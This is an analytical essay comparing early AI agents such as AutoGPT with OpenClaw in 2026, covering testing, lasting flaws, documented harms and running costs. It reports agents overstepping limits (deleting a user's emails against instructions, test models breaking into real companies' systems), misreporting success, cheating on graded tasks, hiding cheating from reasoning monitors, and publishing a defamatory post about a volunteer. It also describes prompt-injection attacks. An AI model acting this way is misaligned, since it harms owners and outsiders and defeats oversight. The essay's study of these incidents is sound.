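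Private testers are more likely to miss failures that depend on how people use an agent day to day. They may not connect the same unusual mix of accounts, leave a task running overnight or put off an update because the last one broke something. A trial with a few hundred volunteers who understood the risks might reveal many of these problems without giving the agent to everyone, but it would still take more people to find failures caused by rare combinations of accounts and habits.

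A fair comparison would start with a version that nobody outside the project has seen. A private team with a fixed budget would test it and seal its list of flaws. The project would then release the version and record every confirmed flaw that the public found over the next six months. Biologists have a method for estimating the number of fish in a lake from two separate catches, and it would work here too. If the private team finds *a* flaws, the public finds *b*, and *m* are on both lists, the total number is roughly

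*a* × *b* / *m*

Suppose the private team finds 40 flaws and the public finds 60, with 24 in common. The estimated total is 100, and the two groups have found 76 between them, so about 24 remain undiscovered. This estimate is probably too low, because both groups tend to find the obvious flaws, which makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance. Still, the project could use it to gauge how much each method misses, which it could not do from a count of advisories.

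The two lists would not be enough to decide between the methods, because a flaw that the public finds has already put owners at risk. The project would also have to record how long owners were exposed to each flaw, how soon most of them installed the repair, and whether anyone suffered a loss before then.

OpenClaw adds features often enough to run an experiment on whether private testing reduces serious flaws. It could release a randomly chosen half of its new features immediately and test the other half privately for two weeks first. If the privately tested features had just as many serious flaws after release, the testing would have achieved little and Mowshowitz's case for learning in public would be stronger. If they had far fewer, owners would have been taking risks that a small team could have spared them by testing features for two weeks before release.

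## Whether lessons from early agents carry over to stronger ones

Finding a flaw early only helps later if stronger agents fail in similar ways and someone has acted on the warning by then. The nearly three years between AutoGPT and OpenClaw are long enough to check both conditions. Agents still follow instructions in hostile text and still have more access than they need. But the early prototypes gave almost no warning that agents would cheat to complete a task, because they were too weak to do so.

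### Which failures lasted

AutoGPT's best-known fault was repeating itself. thezvi relayed the advice to watch it in case it got stuck in a loop, and called the problem easy enough to fix. That was mostly right, though better models probably did more to fix it than better scaffolds. *From AutoGPT to OpenClaw* describes a user who asked an OpenClaw agent to book a restaurant table. The booking site had none available, so the agent downloaded voice software, phoned the restaurant and got one. The story is second-hand, and the person telling it sells more tightly managed agents, but it resembles the Marrakesh episode.

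Lessons about prompt injection have carried over much better. In June 2023 the security firm Positive Security showed, in *Hacking Auto-GPT and escaping its docker container*, that a hostile web page could get AutoGPT to run an attacker's code when the user had only asked for a summary. AutoGPT normally asked the user to approve each command, but the attacker could make that request misleading. AutoGPT's developers fixed several of the specific flaws. But models still often can't reliably tell instructions from data, according to Xu and Chen's 2026 review of research on agents like OpenClaw, *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks*.

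| Failure | In 2023 | In 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless loops | AutoGPT users had to watch for repeated steps | One OpenClaw agent retried a task all night | Faded, but can cost more when nobody is watching |
| False reports of success | Users complained of invented answers | Ash claimed to have deleted a secret that was still in the mailbox | Persisted |
| Excess permissions | AutoGPT could run code, and people gave it a bitcoin wallet tool | By default, an OpenClaw agent can do anything its owner can do on the computer | Persisted, with more accounts attached |
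| Prompt injection | A web page could take over AutoGPT | An email or web page can take over an OpenClaw agent | Persisted |
| Unwanted means to a goal | Agents rarely got far enough | Agents use keys they come across and cheat on tests | Largely new |

Nobody counted failures the same way in both years, and the evidence from 2023 is mostly anecdotal. The table can therefore show which kinds of failure persisted, but not how much their frequency changed.

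False reports may have become harder to notice. AutoGPT left work visibly half done, while a stronger agent may get nine steps right and misreport the tenth. *Superhuman articulacy as an LLM safety target* separates two reasons why agents mislead their operators. Some agents can't explain clearly what they did, and some tend to overstate it. A better model might fix the first problem but not the second.

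Agents also don't always follow instructions. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) recounts how a safety director at Meta told her OpenClaw agent to check with her before acting on her emails, but it began deleting them anyway. A similar story from 2023 described an AutoGPT agent that tried to gain extra powers over its machine and then delete its own environment, but many readers doubted it and asked for proof.

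OpenClaw has also made some old weaknesses more dangerous by combining them. Xu and Chen trace how one hostile email can end up in an agent's memory and then spread through add-ons and scheduled jobs. AutoGPT had a memory and plug-ins too, but not many owners left it running for months with their accounts connected, so the prototype could not show how bad the combination would be.

### The same flaws in closed products

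A flaw in OpenClaw is more useful to know about if commercial agents share it. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that a team at IBM Research ran in 2025 on unnamed proprietary agents. The team wanted to know whether stricter coding standards and formal reviews had prevented the weaknesses that researchers kept finding in open agents, and found that they had not in these two products.

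The first was an assistant that diagnosed bugs in code on GitHub and proposed repairs. It started when a project's owner tagged a bug report. Anyone could write a report, and the testers hid instructions in formatting that GitHub doesn't display. The owner saw an ordinary complaint, but the model received the whole text. The assistant could use only permitted commands, but some of those could launch other commands. The testers ran their own commands on the server hosting a test copy of the product, and could reach stored copies of other projects' code. The existing monitoring raised no alarm because the activity appeared to come from a trusted internal service.

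The developers had argued that an owner who tags a report is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". Two years earlier, Positive Security had publicly shown how an attacker could mislead the people approving AutoGPT's commands. Either the developers had not seen this warning or they had not thought it applied to them.

The second product let customers build their own chatbots. When the testers asked for code that would give an outside machine control of the server, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The platform also kept files from earlier sessions, and another customer might have been able to read them.

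Two tests can't establish how common such flaws are. The team also had the first product's source code, although they think a determined attacker could have succeeded without it. Still, the finding casts some doubt on the assumption that a company's internal review would have caught what OpenClaw's users found in public.

Eykholt and colleagues write that companies often take inspiration from influential open agents or copy them outright. They cite no source for this, and OpenClaw can hardly have been the model for either product, since it began in late November 2025. The first assistant's tools for reading files did resemble those of OpenHands, an older open agent. I suspect much of the overlap in flaws arises because developers all build roughly the same agent loop and trust it too much.

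How easily a lesson carries over from one agent to another depends partly on why the two are similar. A company that copied OpenClaw's code can install the project's fixes, but one that arrived at a similar design independently has to notice that a flaw found in OpenClaw also affects its own product, and then write its own fix.

### Whether agents' steps stayed readable

In 2023, Christiano's hopes for agents depended partly on how people would build them. He expected an agent to break a task into steps a person could understand, and to choose steps a person would approve of. An agent like that has little opportunity for reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what its makers intended. He thought agents might become as useful as people before reward hacking became a serious problem.

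Commenters disagreed with Christiano's argument. One predicted that companies would train agents end to end, giving them long tasks in complicated environments and using reinforcement learning to reward good results, however the agents got them. These agents would do more of their planning internally, where nobody could read it. Christiano replied that this training would improve agents' performance marginally at most. He expected written reasoning and tool use to become increasingly important.

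He was right about written reasoning and tools, since OpenClaw's plans, tool requests and memory files are text that an owner can read. But the commenters were right about training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described training its R1 models largely by rewarding correct final answers, and other leading companies were also using reinforcement learning heavily.

Serious reward hacking came soon afterwards. METR, a research group that grew out of the team whose publications Christiano was defending, described it in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). On one set of research engineering tasks, OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 39 of 128 attempts. In one case, METR asked it to write a faster program, but it found the answer that the grading software had already calculated and submitted that instead. On a broader set of tasks, o3 cheated in only 8 of 1,087 attempts,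 perhaps because it usually could not see how METR would score them. The model had not simply misunderstood the request, because when METR asked it ten times whether the user wanted this kind of cheating, it answered no every time.

If people could trust a model's written reasoning, they could at least catch the cheating. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). A second model that read the reasoning caught 95 per cent of the cheating in their programming tasks, compared with 60 per cent when it saw only the actions. When the researchers then penalised the first model for reasoning that looked like cheating, it learned to keep cheating without writing about it.

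Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported a less encouraging result the same year in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They put hints in test questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time. For DeepSeek's R1, the figure was 39 per cent. The two studies are compatible, because a model may need to work out an elaborate cheat in writing but can use a hint without writing anything down. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore a decent way to detect complicated misbehaviour, as long as nobody trains the model to keep signs of it out of its reasoning, but a poor way to detect simple misbehaviour.

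By 2026 American officials were treating such behaviour as something to plan for. In January the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for advice on securing agents. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) listed models that game their instructions among the risks, even when no attacker is involved. In October, NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, went further. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises companies to build their controls on the expectation that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

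Public experiments with AutoGPT could not have revealed much of this, because the tendency came from training that GPT-4 had not had. Early prototypes were a fair guide to what goes wrong when a scaffold mixes a stranger's text with an owner's permissions, but a poor guide to what later models would do with the same permissions when no stranger was involved. ChaosGPT's two tweets may even have reassured people.

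### What people did about it

NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative was probably not a response to OpenClaw, although it launched on 17 February 2026, about three weeks after OpenClaw became famous. NIST had filed its request for advice on 7 January, when OpenClaw was still a little-known project called Clawdbot, and the request cited the agency's own January 2025 research on hijacking agents.

The initiative's stated aims don't point to OpenClaw either, and NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* never mentions it. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open protocols, and research into agents' security and identity, so that people will adopt agents with confidence and the United States will stay ahead. FDD, a Washington think tank, read it as a move against China in *Eyeing China’s Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative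 for AI Agents* (2026). OpenClaw may have influenced the advice NIST received, since the deadline for submitting it was 9 March, but NIST would very probably have done this work anyway. The resulting guidelines will be voluntary, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

Company bans have a much clearer link to OpenClaw. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* quotes a Wired report about Jason Grad, who runs a start-up with 20 employees. He told them to keep the program off company hardware and away from work accounts because nobody had vetted it. An executive at Meta told his team they could lose their jobs for running it on their usual work laptops.

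According to Wired, Grad sent his warning on 26 January, before any of his employees had installed OpenClaw. Three days later, the maintainers released a fix for the flaw that leaked access tokens. Grad was responding to what the program could access, not to a failure. This is weak evidence against the idea that people act only after something goes wrong, though he had no reason to look at OpenClaw until it became popular.

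Bans like these may be hard to sustain. Goldman (2026), in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, reports that security experts saw OpenClaw as a preview of agents that companies would later feel pressure to deploy. Lin wrote in September that organisations still made little use of agents that run continuously, and that they mainly asked for a stronger common standard of security and governance. The project responded with OpenClaw Enterprise, which started inside OpenAI. OpenAI donated it to OpenClaw's foundation, and Red Hat and Nvidia have since helped develop it. It doesn't help a parent who runs the ordinary version at home, and Lin is promoting a product, but it is still the most direct case of complaints about OpenClaw leading to a new design.

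In March, Chinese authorities responded to OpenClaw's rapid spread by warning government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, not to install it on office devices, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). Several had to tell their superiors about any copies they already had, for security checks and possible removal. The story relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it, but there were also public warnings at the time. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that the industry ministry's vulnerability database published security guidelines and that the central bank issued its own warning about AI in finance. The notices were about potential risks, so they are evidence that officials took the program's weaknesses seriously,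 but not that anyone had suffered a loss.

It is harder to credit OpenClaw with the October guidance from NIST and the two security agencies. They wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, a few months after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their tests. They define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed, which excludes actions caused by prompt injection. The definition might cover an agent that deletes emails after its owner told it to ask first, but not one that forwards a bank statement because a newsletter contained an instruction to do so.

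Much of the advice would have suited OpenClaw's owners. It includes giving an agent only the access it needs, limiting its network connections to an approved list and being able to shut it down quickly. But the agencies present these measures as extensions of existing cybersecurity practice, and engineers were recommending that kind of limit on access long before anyone had built an agent. NIST (2026) followed in November with a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and defences against them. It also continues earlier work, a catalogue of attacks on machine learning that NIST published in 2025.

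In their October guidance, the agencies advise companies to set criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses before any happen. This is close to what Mowshowitz wanted in 2023, when he asked people to say in advance which results would frighten them. The advice is voluntary, so a company that dislikes a result's score can still change the scale, as he expected.

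## What harm careless deployment has done, and to whom

Officials and employers restricted OpenClaw mostly because of the harm it could do. The damage traced to it is much smaller than headlines about exposed agents suggest, and most of it fell on deployers. In the best-documented case of an OpenClaw agent hurting an outsider, the agent attacked a volunteer's reputation. The agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic.

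### Counting exposed agents

Security firms look for exposed instances by scanning the internet for OpenClaw's control page, where an owner manages the agent. Anyone who can load that page and get past its login can give the agent orders.

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that exposed OpenClaw instances rose from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week, reaching 21,639 on 31 January 2026. Censys, which catalogues internet-connected machines, searched for pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control". Steinberger had renamed the project OpenClaw only days earlier, so the search would have missed any instance whose page already had the new name. At least 30 per cent of the instances appeared to be on Alibaba's cloud service, though Censys warns that its scans may cover some networks better than others.

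Later counts were much larger. Cruz, in *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, published one by the security firm Bitsight, and *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* reported one by SecurityScorecard. During an interview at a conference in late March, Etay Maor of the security firm Cato Networks searched Censys's data and, according to Claw Times, found almost half a million instances, up from 230,000 a week earlier. But longform.social cites a far lower Censys figure for the end of that month. AI Insight Log, in *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online*, describes a public "watchboard" that lists exposed instances one by one.

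| Who counted | When (2026) | Exposed instances | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Pages with either of two old titles |
| Bitsight | 27 January to 8 February | More than 30,000 | Copies seen at any point in the period |
| SecurityScorecard | February | More than 135,000 | Copies its scans had discovered |
| Maor, using Censys | Late March | Almost 500,000 | Matches in a live search |
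| Censys, cited by longform.social | 31 March | 63,070 | Live copies, identified by how the software responds |
| The watchboard | Undated | 250,586 | Entries in a public list |

The two figures from late March differ by a factor of eight, although both come from Censys scans about a week apart. The number of users can't have changed that much, so the difference probably comes from the method. A broad search can match unrelated servers, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, or the same copy several times if it answers at several addresses. A stricter check confirms that the software is OpenClaw and is still running. A total for a whole period, like Bitsight's, also includes copies that their owners have since switched off. longform.social describes a fall of 53 per cent between February and the end of March, but it compares SecurityScorecard's number with Censys's, so some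 of the fall may not be real.

None of these figures measures damage. Censys found that most of the copies it could reach still required an access token, but others were open to anyone. MITRE (2026), an American research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, describes a security researcher who found hundreds of exposed control pages in January and used them to access stored credentials and run commands. A criminal could have done the same to those owners, but this case doesn't show that one did.

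The scans also miss owners who are at risk in other ways. As longform.social points out, closing the connection removes a copy from the scans but doesn't change what the agent can do or which files it can reach.

### Stolen passwords and a deleted inbox

Criminals have attacked owners through ClawHub, the directory of skills. The security firm Koi Security audited 2,857 skills there and found that 341, about 12 per cent, were malicious. Li and colleagues report that the total reached 1,184 as the investigation widened. It is hard to infer the share of malicious skills from this total, because the directory was growing quickly.

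Koi discovered the campaign, known as ClawHavoc, in late January. SecurityWeek's *OpenClaw Security Issues Continue as SecureClaw Open Source Tool Debuts* reports that the attackers uploaded professional-looking skills with instructions to install a helper program first. The helper installed software that steals passwords and other private data, including the keys to OpenClaw itself. An attacker with those keys could remotely control the agent and every service connected to it. The attackers were deceiving the owner, so an agent better at resisting prompt injection would not have helped much.

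There is no reliable count of the victims. Many of the 1,184 malicious skills may never have been installed. If each was installed by one owner, there would be about 1,200 victims, and if each was installed by twenty, nearly 24,000.

Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, cite a larger figure from Cisco, which found at least one vulnerability in 26 per cent of about 31,000 public agent skills. But a vulnerability is usually a mistake by a well-meaning author, and attackers may never use it, so these skills shouldn't be counted with the malicious ones. Automatic scanning has not ended the attacks. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, reported new cases in late June, including two that stole data from Macs.

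Some people lost money without running an agent. While Steinberger was changing the project's name in January, scammers launched a cryptocurrency called $CLAWD. It reached a market value of $16 million before he disowned it and the price collapsed. Binns (2026) writes in *OpenClaw and Moltbook* that the scammers made millions. OpenClaw's fame made the fraud possible, but a sudden craze for a closed product could have attracted the same scammers.

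Owners can also suffer losses when no attacker is involved. The safety director at Meta had told her OpenClaw agent to ask first, but it deleted her emails anyway. She would have lost nothing if the agent had been able to read her mail but not delete it. The lasting damage may have been slight, since most email services keep deleted messages for a few weeks. But she works on AI safety, so it is hard to blame the incident on a beginner's ignorance.

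### Moltbook

Moltbook's open database also put agents' owners at risk, because it contained keys that would have let a stranger post as any agent there. The owners had chosen to sign their agents up but had not agreed to share the keys. OpenClaw's maintainers could not fix the problem because Moltbook was a separate project.

Someone with a stolen key could have embarrassed people through impersonation. Because agents on Moltbook read each other's posts, that person could also have used one agent's account to send hostile instructions to many others. The exposure was serious, but it is not evidence that anyone suffered a loss.

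An agent can also reveal private information on the site without any break-in. Binns quotes one that announced it could now control its owner's phone, then listed the kinds of video it had found in the owner's TikTok feed, including skating crews from Texas. That disclosure hurt nobody, but an agent with access to email could just as easily post about a message from the owner's friend, who never chose to deal with agents.

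### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts, downloaded about 130 million times a month. He and his colleagues were getting so many poor AI-written contributions that they had begun to require a human who understood each new piece of code. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh closed the submission as a matter of routine. He had set that task aside for beginners and had spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to do it.

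The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". In his first account of the post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (copied on Longterm Wiki), Shambaugh wrote that the agent had gone through his past contributions and searched the internet for personal information. He said it accused him of prejudice and hypocrisy, speculated that he felt threatened, and presented invented details as fact. The agent later published an apology, but Willison noted at the time that it was still active in a whole set of other projects.

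In a second post, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to its post. This is only his impression of comments about himself, but it suggests that the attack persuaded some people. The news site Ars Technica then published an article containing quotations that he had never said or written. It withdrew the article and admitted that an AI tool had made them up. Within days, two unconnected AI systems had generated false statements about him that became public, although the second set was published through a reporter's mistake, not by an agent.

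Shambaugh spent hours that first day writing a reply, which he thinks has worked for now. He considers himself unusually well prepared. For instance, he recognised that the author was an AI, so he did not have to wonder whether an obsessive stranger might come after him in person.

It is still uncertain whether anyone told the agent to attack him. Shambaugh obtained its GitHub records, which show that it was active for 59 hours straight and published the attack eight hours in. About six days after the attack, the person who ran the agent came forward anonymously. The AI Incident Database's copy of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) includes much of their statement. They called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find bugs, submit fixes and blog about its work, and their replies to it were usually five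 to ten words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. In one line they wrote that they did tell the agent what to say, but the context suggests they left out a "not".

The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md, the file that describes its persona. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down, to champion free speech, and not to be an asshole. It contained no instruction to attack anyone, and Shambaugh found none of the usual tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. The operator could not say when two of the most combative lines had appeared. The agent could edit the file, so it may have written them itself.

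Shambaugh gives a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without anyone directing or approving the post, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. He thinks the agent's long, researched posts appeared too quickly for a person to have written them by hand, and the operator's own prose is quite different. But nobody can verify an anonymous statement, and someone created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story taking off. That suggests a possible motive for staging the incident, though Shambaugh suspects unconnected opportunists created the currency. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted* (2026) reports that the operator has deleted the machines the agent ran on, so better evidence may never emerge.

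The case is awkward for supporters of restricted deployment because the operator had taken some of the precautions they recommend. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, much like the one 1Password's customer used. This protected the operator's personal data but not Shambaugh, because the agent could still publish whatever it wrote. Requiring a person to approve each post might have protected him, if the operator had actually read the posts. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

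### The agents that escaped from OpenAI and Anthropic

Closed development has led to more serious intrusions than any confirmed case involving OpenClaw. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. At the end of that month, ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reported that the models had affected more outside organisations than OpenAI first said. OpenAI published its full findings in August, alongside technical reports from two independent research firms, but Forlini's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI had still left some things out. OpenAI has also described incidents at outside firms that test its models, including one in which a test meant to be offline was mistakenly connected to the internet.

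OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had entered real systems belonging to three organisations. The models had been instructed to break into fictional targets and told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. In the worst incident, which involved one company and four of the runs, the model obtained credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's real data. In all four runs, the model recognised that the company was real but continued.

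Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. This is plausible for the runs in which a model believed everything was part of the exercise. It is less convincing for the four in which the model knew otherwise, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in the milder explanation.

Once Anthropic knew what had happened, it acted much faster than MJ Rathbun's operator, who left the agent running for six days after the attack and later destroyed the evidence. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, identified all three incidents the next day, and contacted the affected organisations three days after that. It could do this because it controlled the tests and had kept the records, whereas nobody has that control over the many copies of OpenClaw.

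When a company runs the agents, outsiders also have someone to pursue. A public interest law group sued OpenAI in September (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). California followed in November, and OpenAI complained that the state appeared to be singling it out (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026). The European Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales, though the law exempts research and some legal experts doubt that it covers these tests. These are still accusations and inquiries, and the companies may win.

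Control of this kind is useless until a company notices that something is wrong. Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April, but it did not look for them until OpenAI's disclosure in July. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach by the end of July had detected the intrusion. If Anthropic had not searched, or had not published what it found, outsiders might never have known there was anyone to hold to account.

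### How much damage there has been

The confirmed harm from OpenClaw looks modest for software that so many people have given access to their accounts. Password theft through malicious skills is probably the largest part of it. The evidence in SecurityWeek's article justifies a warning, but doesn't support its closing accusation of "mass carnage on the internet". The article reports one campaign of theft, some flaws that attackers were exploiting in old versions, and Censys's count of exposed instances.

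Mowshowitz expected nearly all the damage to fall on people who had chosen to run the agents. The recorded cases mostly support him, and Shambaugh is the clear exception. But harm to an owner can easily spread to other people. If a parent installs a malicious skill that lets a thief into their inbox, the thief can read messages from the school and other families. A count of exposed instances or malicious skills would not include those people.

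Other harms are spread across so many people, and are so small for each, that they tend to go unreported. MJ Rathbun submitted code to projects across open source, and volunteers had to spend time dealing with it. Each submission may have taken only a few minutes, and most maintainers would have closed it without writing about it.

Much serious harm probably goes unreported too. Software that steals passwords is designed to go unnoticed, and someone who loses money in June has little reason to suspect a skill they installed in February. If two organisations with their own online systems failed to notice Anthropic's models, a parent with a home laptop is unlikely to do better. Even victims of obvious harm may not realise that an agent caused it. Shambaugh might have blamed an angry programmer if MJ Rathbun hadn't identified itself as an OpenClaw agent.

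Publicity can also make the damage look larger than it is. Readers can easily mistake half a million exposed copies for half a million victims. The strangest stories spread furthest, and some of them are not about agents. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study, which estimated that people posing as agents produced 54 per cent of the activity on Moltbook.

Stronger models would probably change the scale of harm to outsiders more than to owners. An owner's direct losses depend mainly on the permissions they have granted. If an agent can make payments from a bank account, a fairly weak model can already empty it, so a stronger one would not increase the loss. Stronger models might even make such losses less common, since smaller and older models are easier to manipulate.

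Harm to outsiders depends much more on the agent's ability. ChaosGPT posted only two tweets in 2023, while MJ Rathbun could research a stranger and write an attack that persuaded some of its readers. The models Anthropic was testing got into companies' systems using only basic techniques. Shambaugh also worries about the number of agents, because one malicious person with a hundred of them could harass thousands of people.

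Newer models show some sign of behaving better when they end up somewhere they shouldn't be. The oldest of Anthropic's three models carried on after identifying its target as real. A later one raised the possibility that it was on the open internet but then rejected it, and the newest stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison. Even the newest model broke into a company's application before it stopped.

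Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what the test models did. Those safeguards also apply when OpenClaw owners use the public models, but not when owners run an open-weight model on a private machine. If open-weight models become as capable as the test models that escaped, the safety of the people they could harm will depend on the limits each owner sets.

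## What agents cost to build and run, and who is legally responsible

The owners who set an agent's limits also pay for its model calls, and an agent can run up a large bill without doing anything useful. It is much less clear who pays when an agent damages a stranger's property. Older law covers parts of that question, but no court appears to have ruled against the author of an open-source agent in such a case.

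### What a heartbeat costs

Writing an agent can cost very little. Steinberger built his prototype in about an hour, according to *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (Roytburg, 2026). Running the project once it became famous cost far more. He said he was losing up to $10,000 a month on the server before he joined OpenAI, and he was also acting as his own legal and security team. That figure excludes most of the running costs, because the agents' owners pay for their own models.

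Some of what owners pay goes on heartbeats. One every 30 minutes is 48 model calls a day, or 1,440 in a 30-day month, and each call includes the agent's instructions and notes even if there is nothing to do. The monthly bill is

1,440 × (*input tokens* × *input price* + *output tokens* × *output price*)

Output tokens cost more than input tokens because a model reads its whole input in one pass but writes its reply one token at a time. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* puts the price of output at roughly five times that of input.

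*Cost Guide*, a software vendor's page about OpenClaw, assumes that each heartbeat uses 6,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens. The input figure looks reasonable, since GraphScope's *OpenClaw Users* (2026) mentions system prompts that had grown to 29,000 characters, or around 7,000 tokens. Two of the agents that Shapira and colleagues tested in February 2026 ran on Claude Opus 4.6, for which Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At those prices, 48 heartbeats a day cost $1.44 for input and 24 cents for output, so the owner pays about $50 a month before the agent does any useful work. The vendor's total was $151 because it used the prices of an older model that cost three times as much.

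Owners can reduce the bill with caching and smaller models. With caching, the supplier stores the processed form of text that doesn't change between calls, such as the instruction files, and charges about a tenth of the normal price to reuse it. Anthropic's standard cache expires after five minutes, so an owner with half-hourly heartbeats needs the one-hour version. In July 2026 Upstash still recommended a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, for bulk work. It cost a fifth as much as Opus 4.6.

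| Model and settings | Input tokens per heartbeat | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 6,000 | $50 |
| Opus 4.6, with 90% of the input cached | 6,000 | $15 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 6,000 | $10 |
| Haiku 4.5, with 90% of the input cached | 6,000 | $3 |
| Opus 4.6, with a long conversation attached | 100,000 | $727 |

The cached figures leave out the small charge for initially storing the text. The last row assumes the scaffold sends a long conversation history with every heartbeat. GraphScope reports that some users repeatedly hit a 200,000-token limit. OpenClaw has optional settings that start each heartbeat in a fresh session and leave out most of the instruction files. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the default interval lengthens to an hour for owners who sign in with an Anthropic account token, which halves the number of calls.

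Other activity can cost more than an agent's heartbeats. *I reduced my OpenClaw token usage by 10x* describes an agent whose owner had slowed its heartbeats and was surprised that the bill kept growing. The agent's logs showed that most of the waste came from old sessions that had never been reset and a daily job that repeated the heartbeat's work. Fixing these and compressing conversations sooner cut usage from about 2.2 million tokens a day to 256,000. The slower heartbeat accounted for only a small share of the saving.

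People who give their agents a lot of work can pay much more. *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, a post on Hugging Face, describes spending over $400 on Claude in a week and mentions people who lost $20 overnight to a misconfigured heartbeat. The writer thought owners could get very far with a $10-a-month subscription to MiniMax, a Chinese model company. But smaller models tend to be easier to manipulate, so the cheapest agent may be the least safe for reading email from strangers.

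### Subscriptions and falling prices

Many owners avoided these bills by connecting OpenClaw to a flat-rate Claude subscription, until Anthropic ended that on 4 April 2026. In an email quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026), Anthropic told customers they could no longer use their subscription limits for "third-party harnesses including OpenClaw". They could pay by use instead, and Anthropic offered a one-time credit worth a month's subscription.

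The Next Web (2026) called the old arrangement a quiet subsidy and reported that some users now faced costs up to 50 times higher. Steinberger, by then at OpenAI, called the change a betrayal of open-source developers. The rise was smaller for at least one heavy user, a Forrester analyst. *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw* put the analyst's new cost at $25 to $50 a day for work that included coding and reviewing documents. That is $750 to $1,500 a month, roughly 4 to 15 times the $100 or $200 for the Claude Max plan that had covered it.

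Anthropic cited limited capacity and said it was putting its own products first. Capacity is expensive. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its publications, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But the decision also favoured Anthropic's own agents over outside ones, and owners who had built their routines around Claude had no say in it.

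Anthropic then announced that from 15 June each plan would include a separate monthly credit for outside agents. Zed, which makes a code editor, lists the amounts as $20, $100 and $200, depending on the plan. The smallest credit would pay for about twelve days of the uncached heartbeat, at $50 a month.

In the long run, prices for the same quality of work are falling fast. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a $50 heartbeat would cost less than $4 after one year. The rate varies a lot with the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found declines of 10- to 1,000-fold a year, and another that found a decline of about 24-fold on one mathematics test but only about 3-fold on a harder one.

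An owner's bill may not fall nearly as quickly as prices, because owners tend to move to stronger models and give them longer jobs. A supplier can also change its terms suddenly. If an owner's costs did rise 50-fold in April 2026, prices would have to fall at Epoch AI's average rate for about eighteen months to bring those costs back to their old level.

### An agent deletes a stranger's photographs

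Suppose the families at a school keep photographs in a shared online folder. One parent gives an OpenClaw agent access to it and installs a free skill from ClawHub that removes duplicate files. The skill's instructions are carelessly written, and without asking for approval, the agent deletes the only copies of pictures belonging to another family, who have never heard of OpenClaw.

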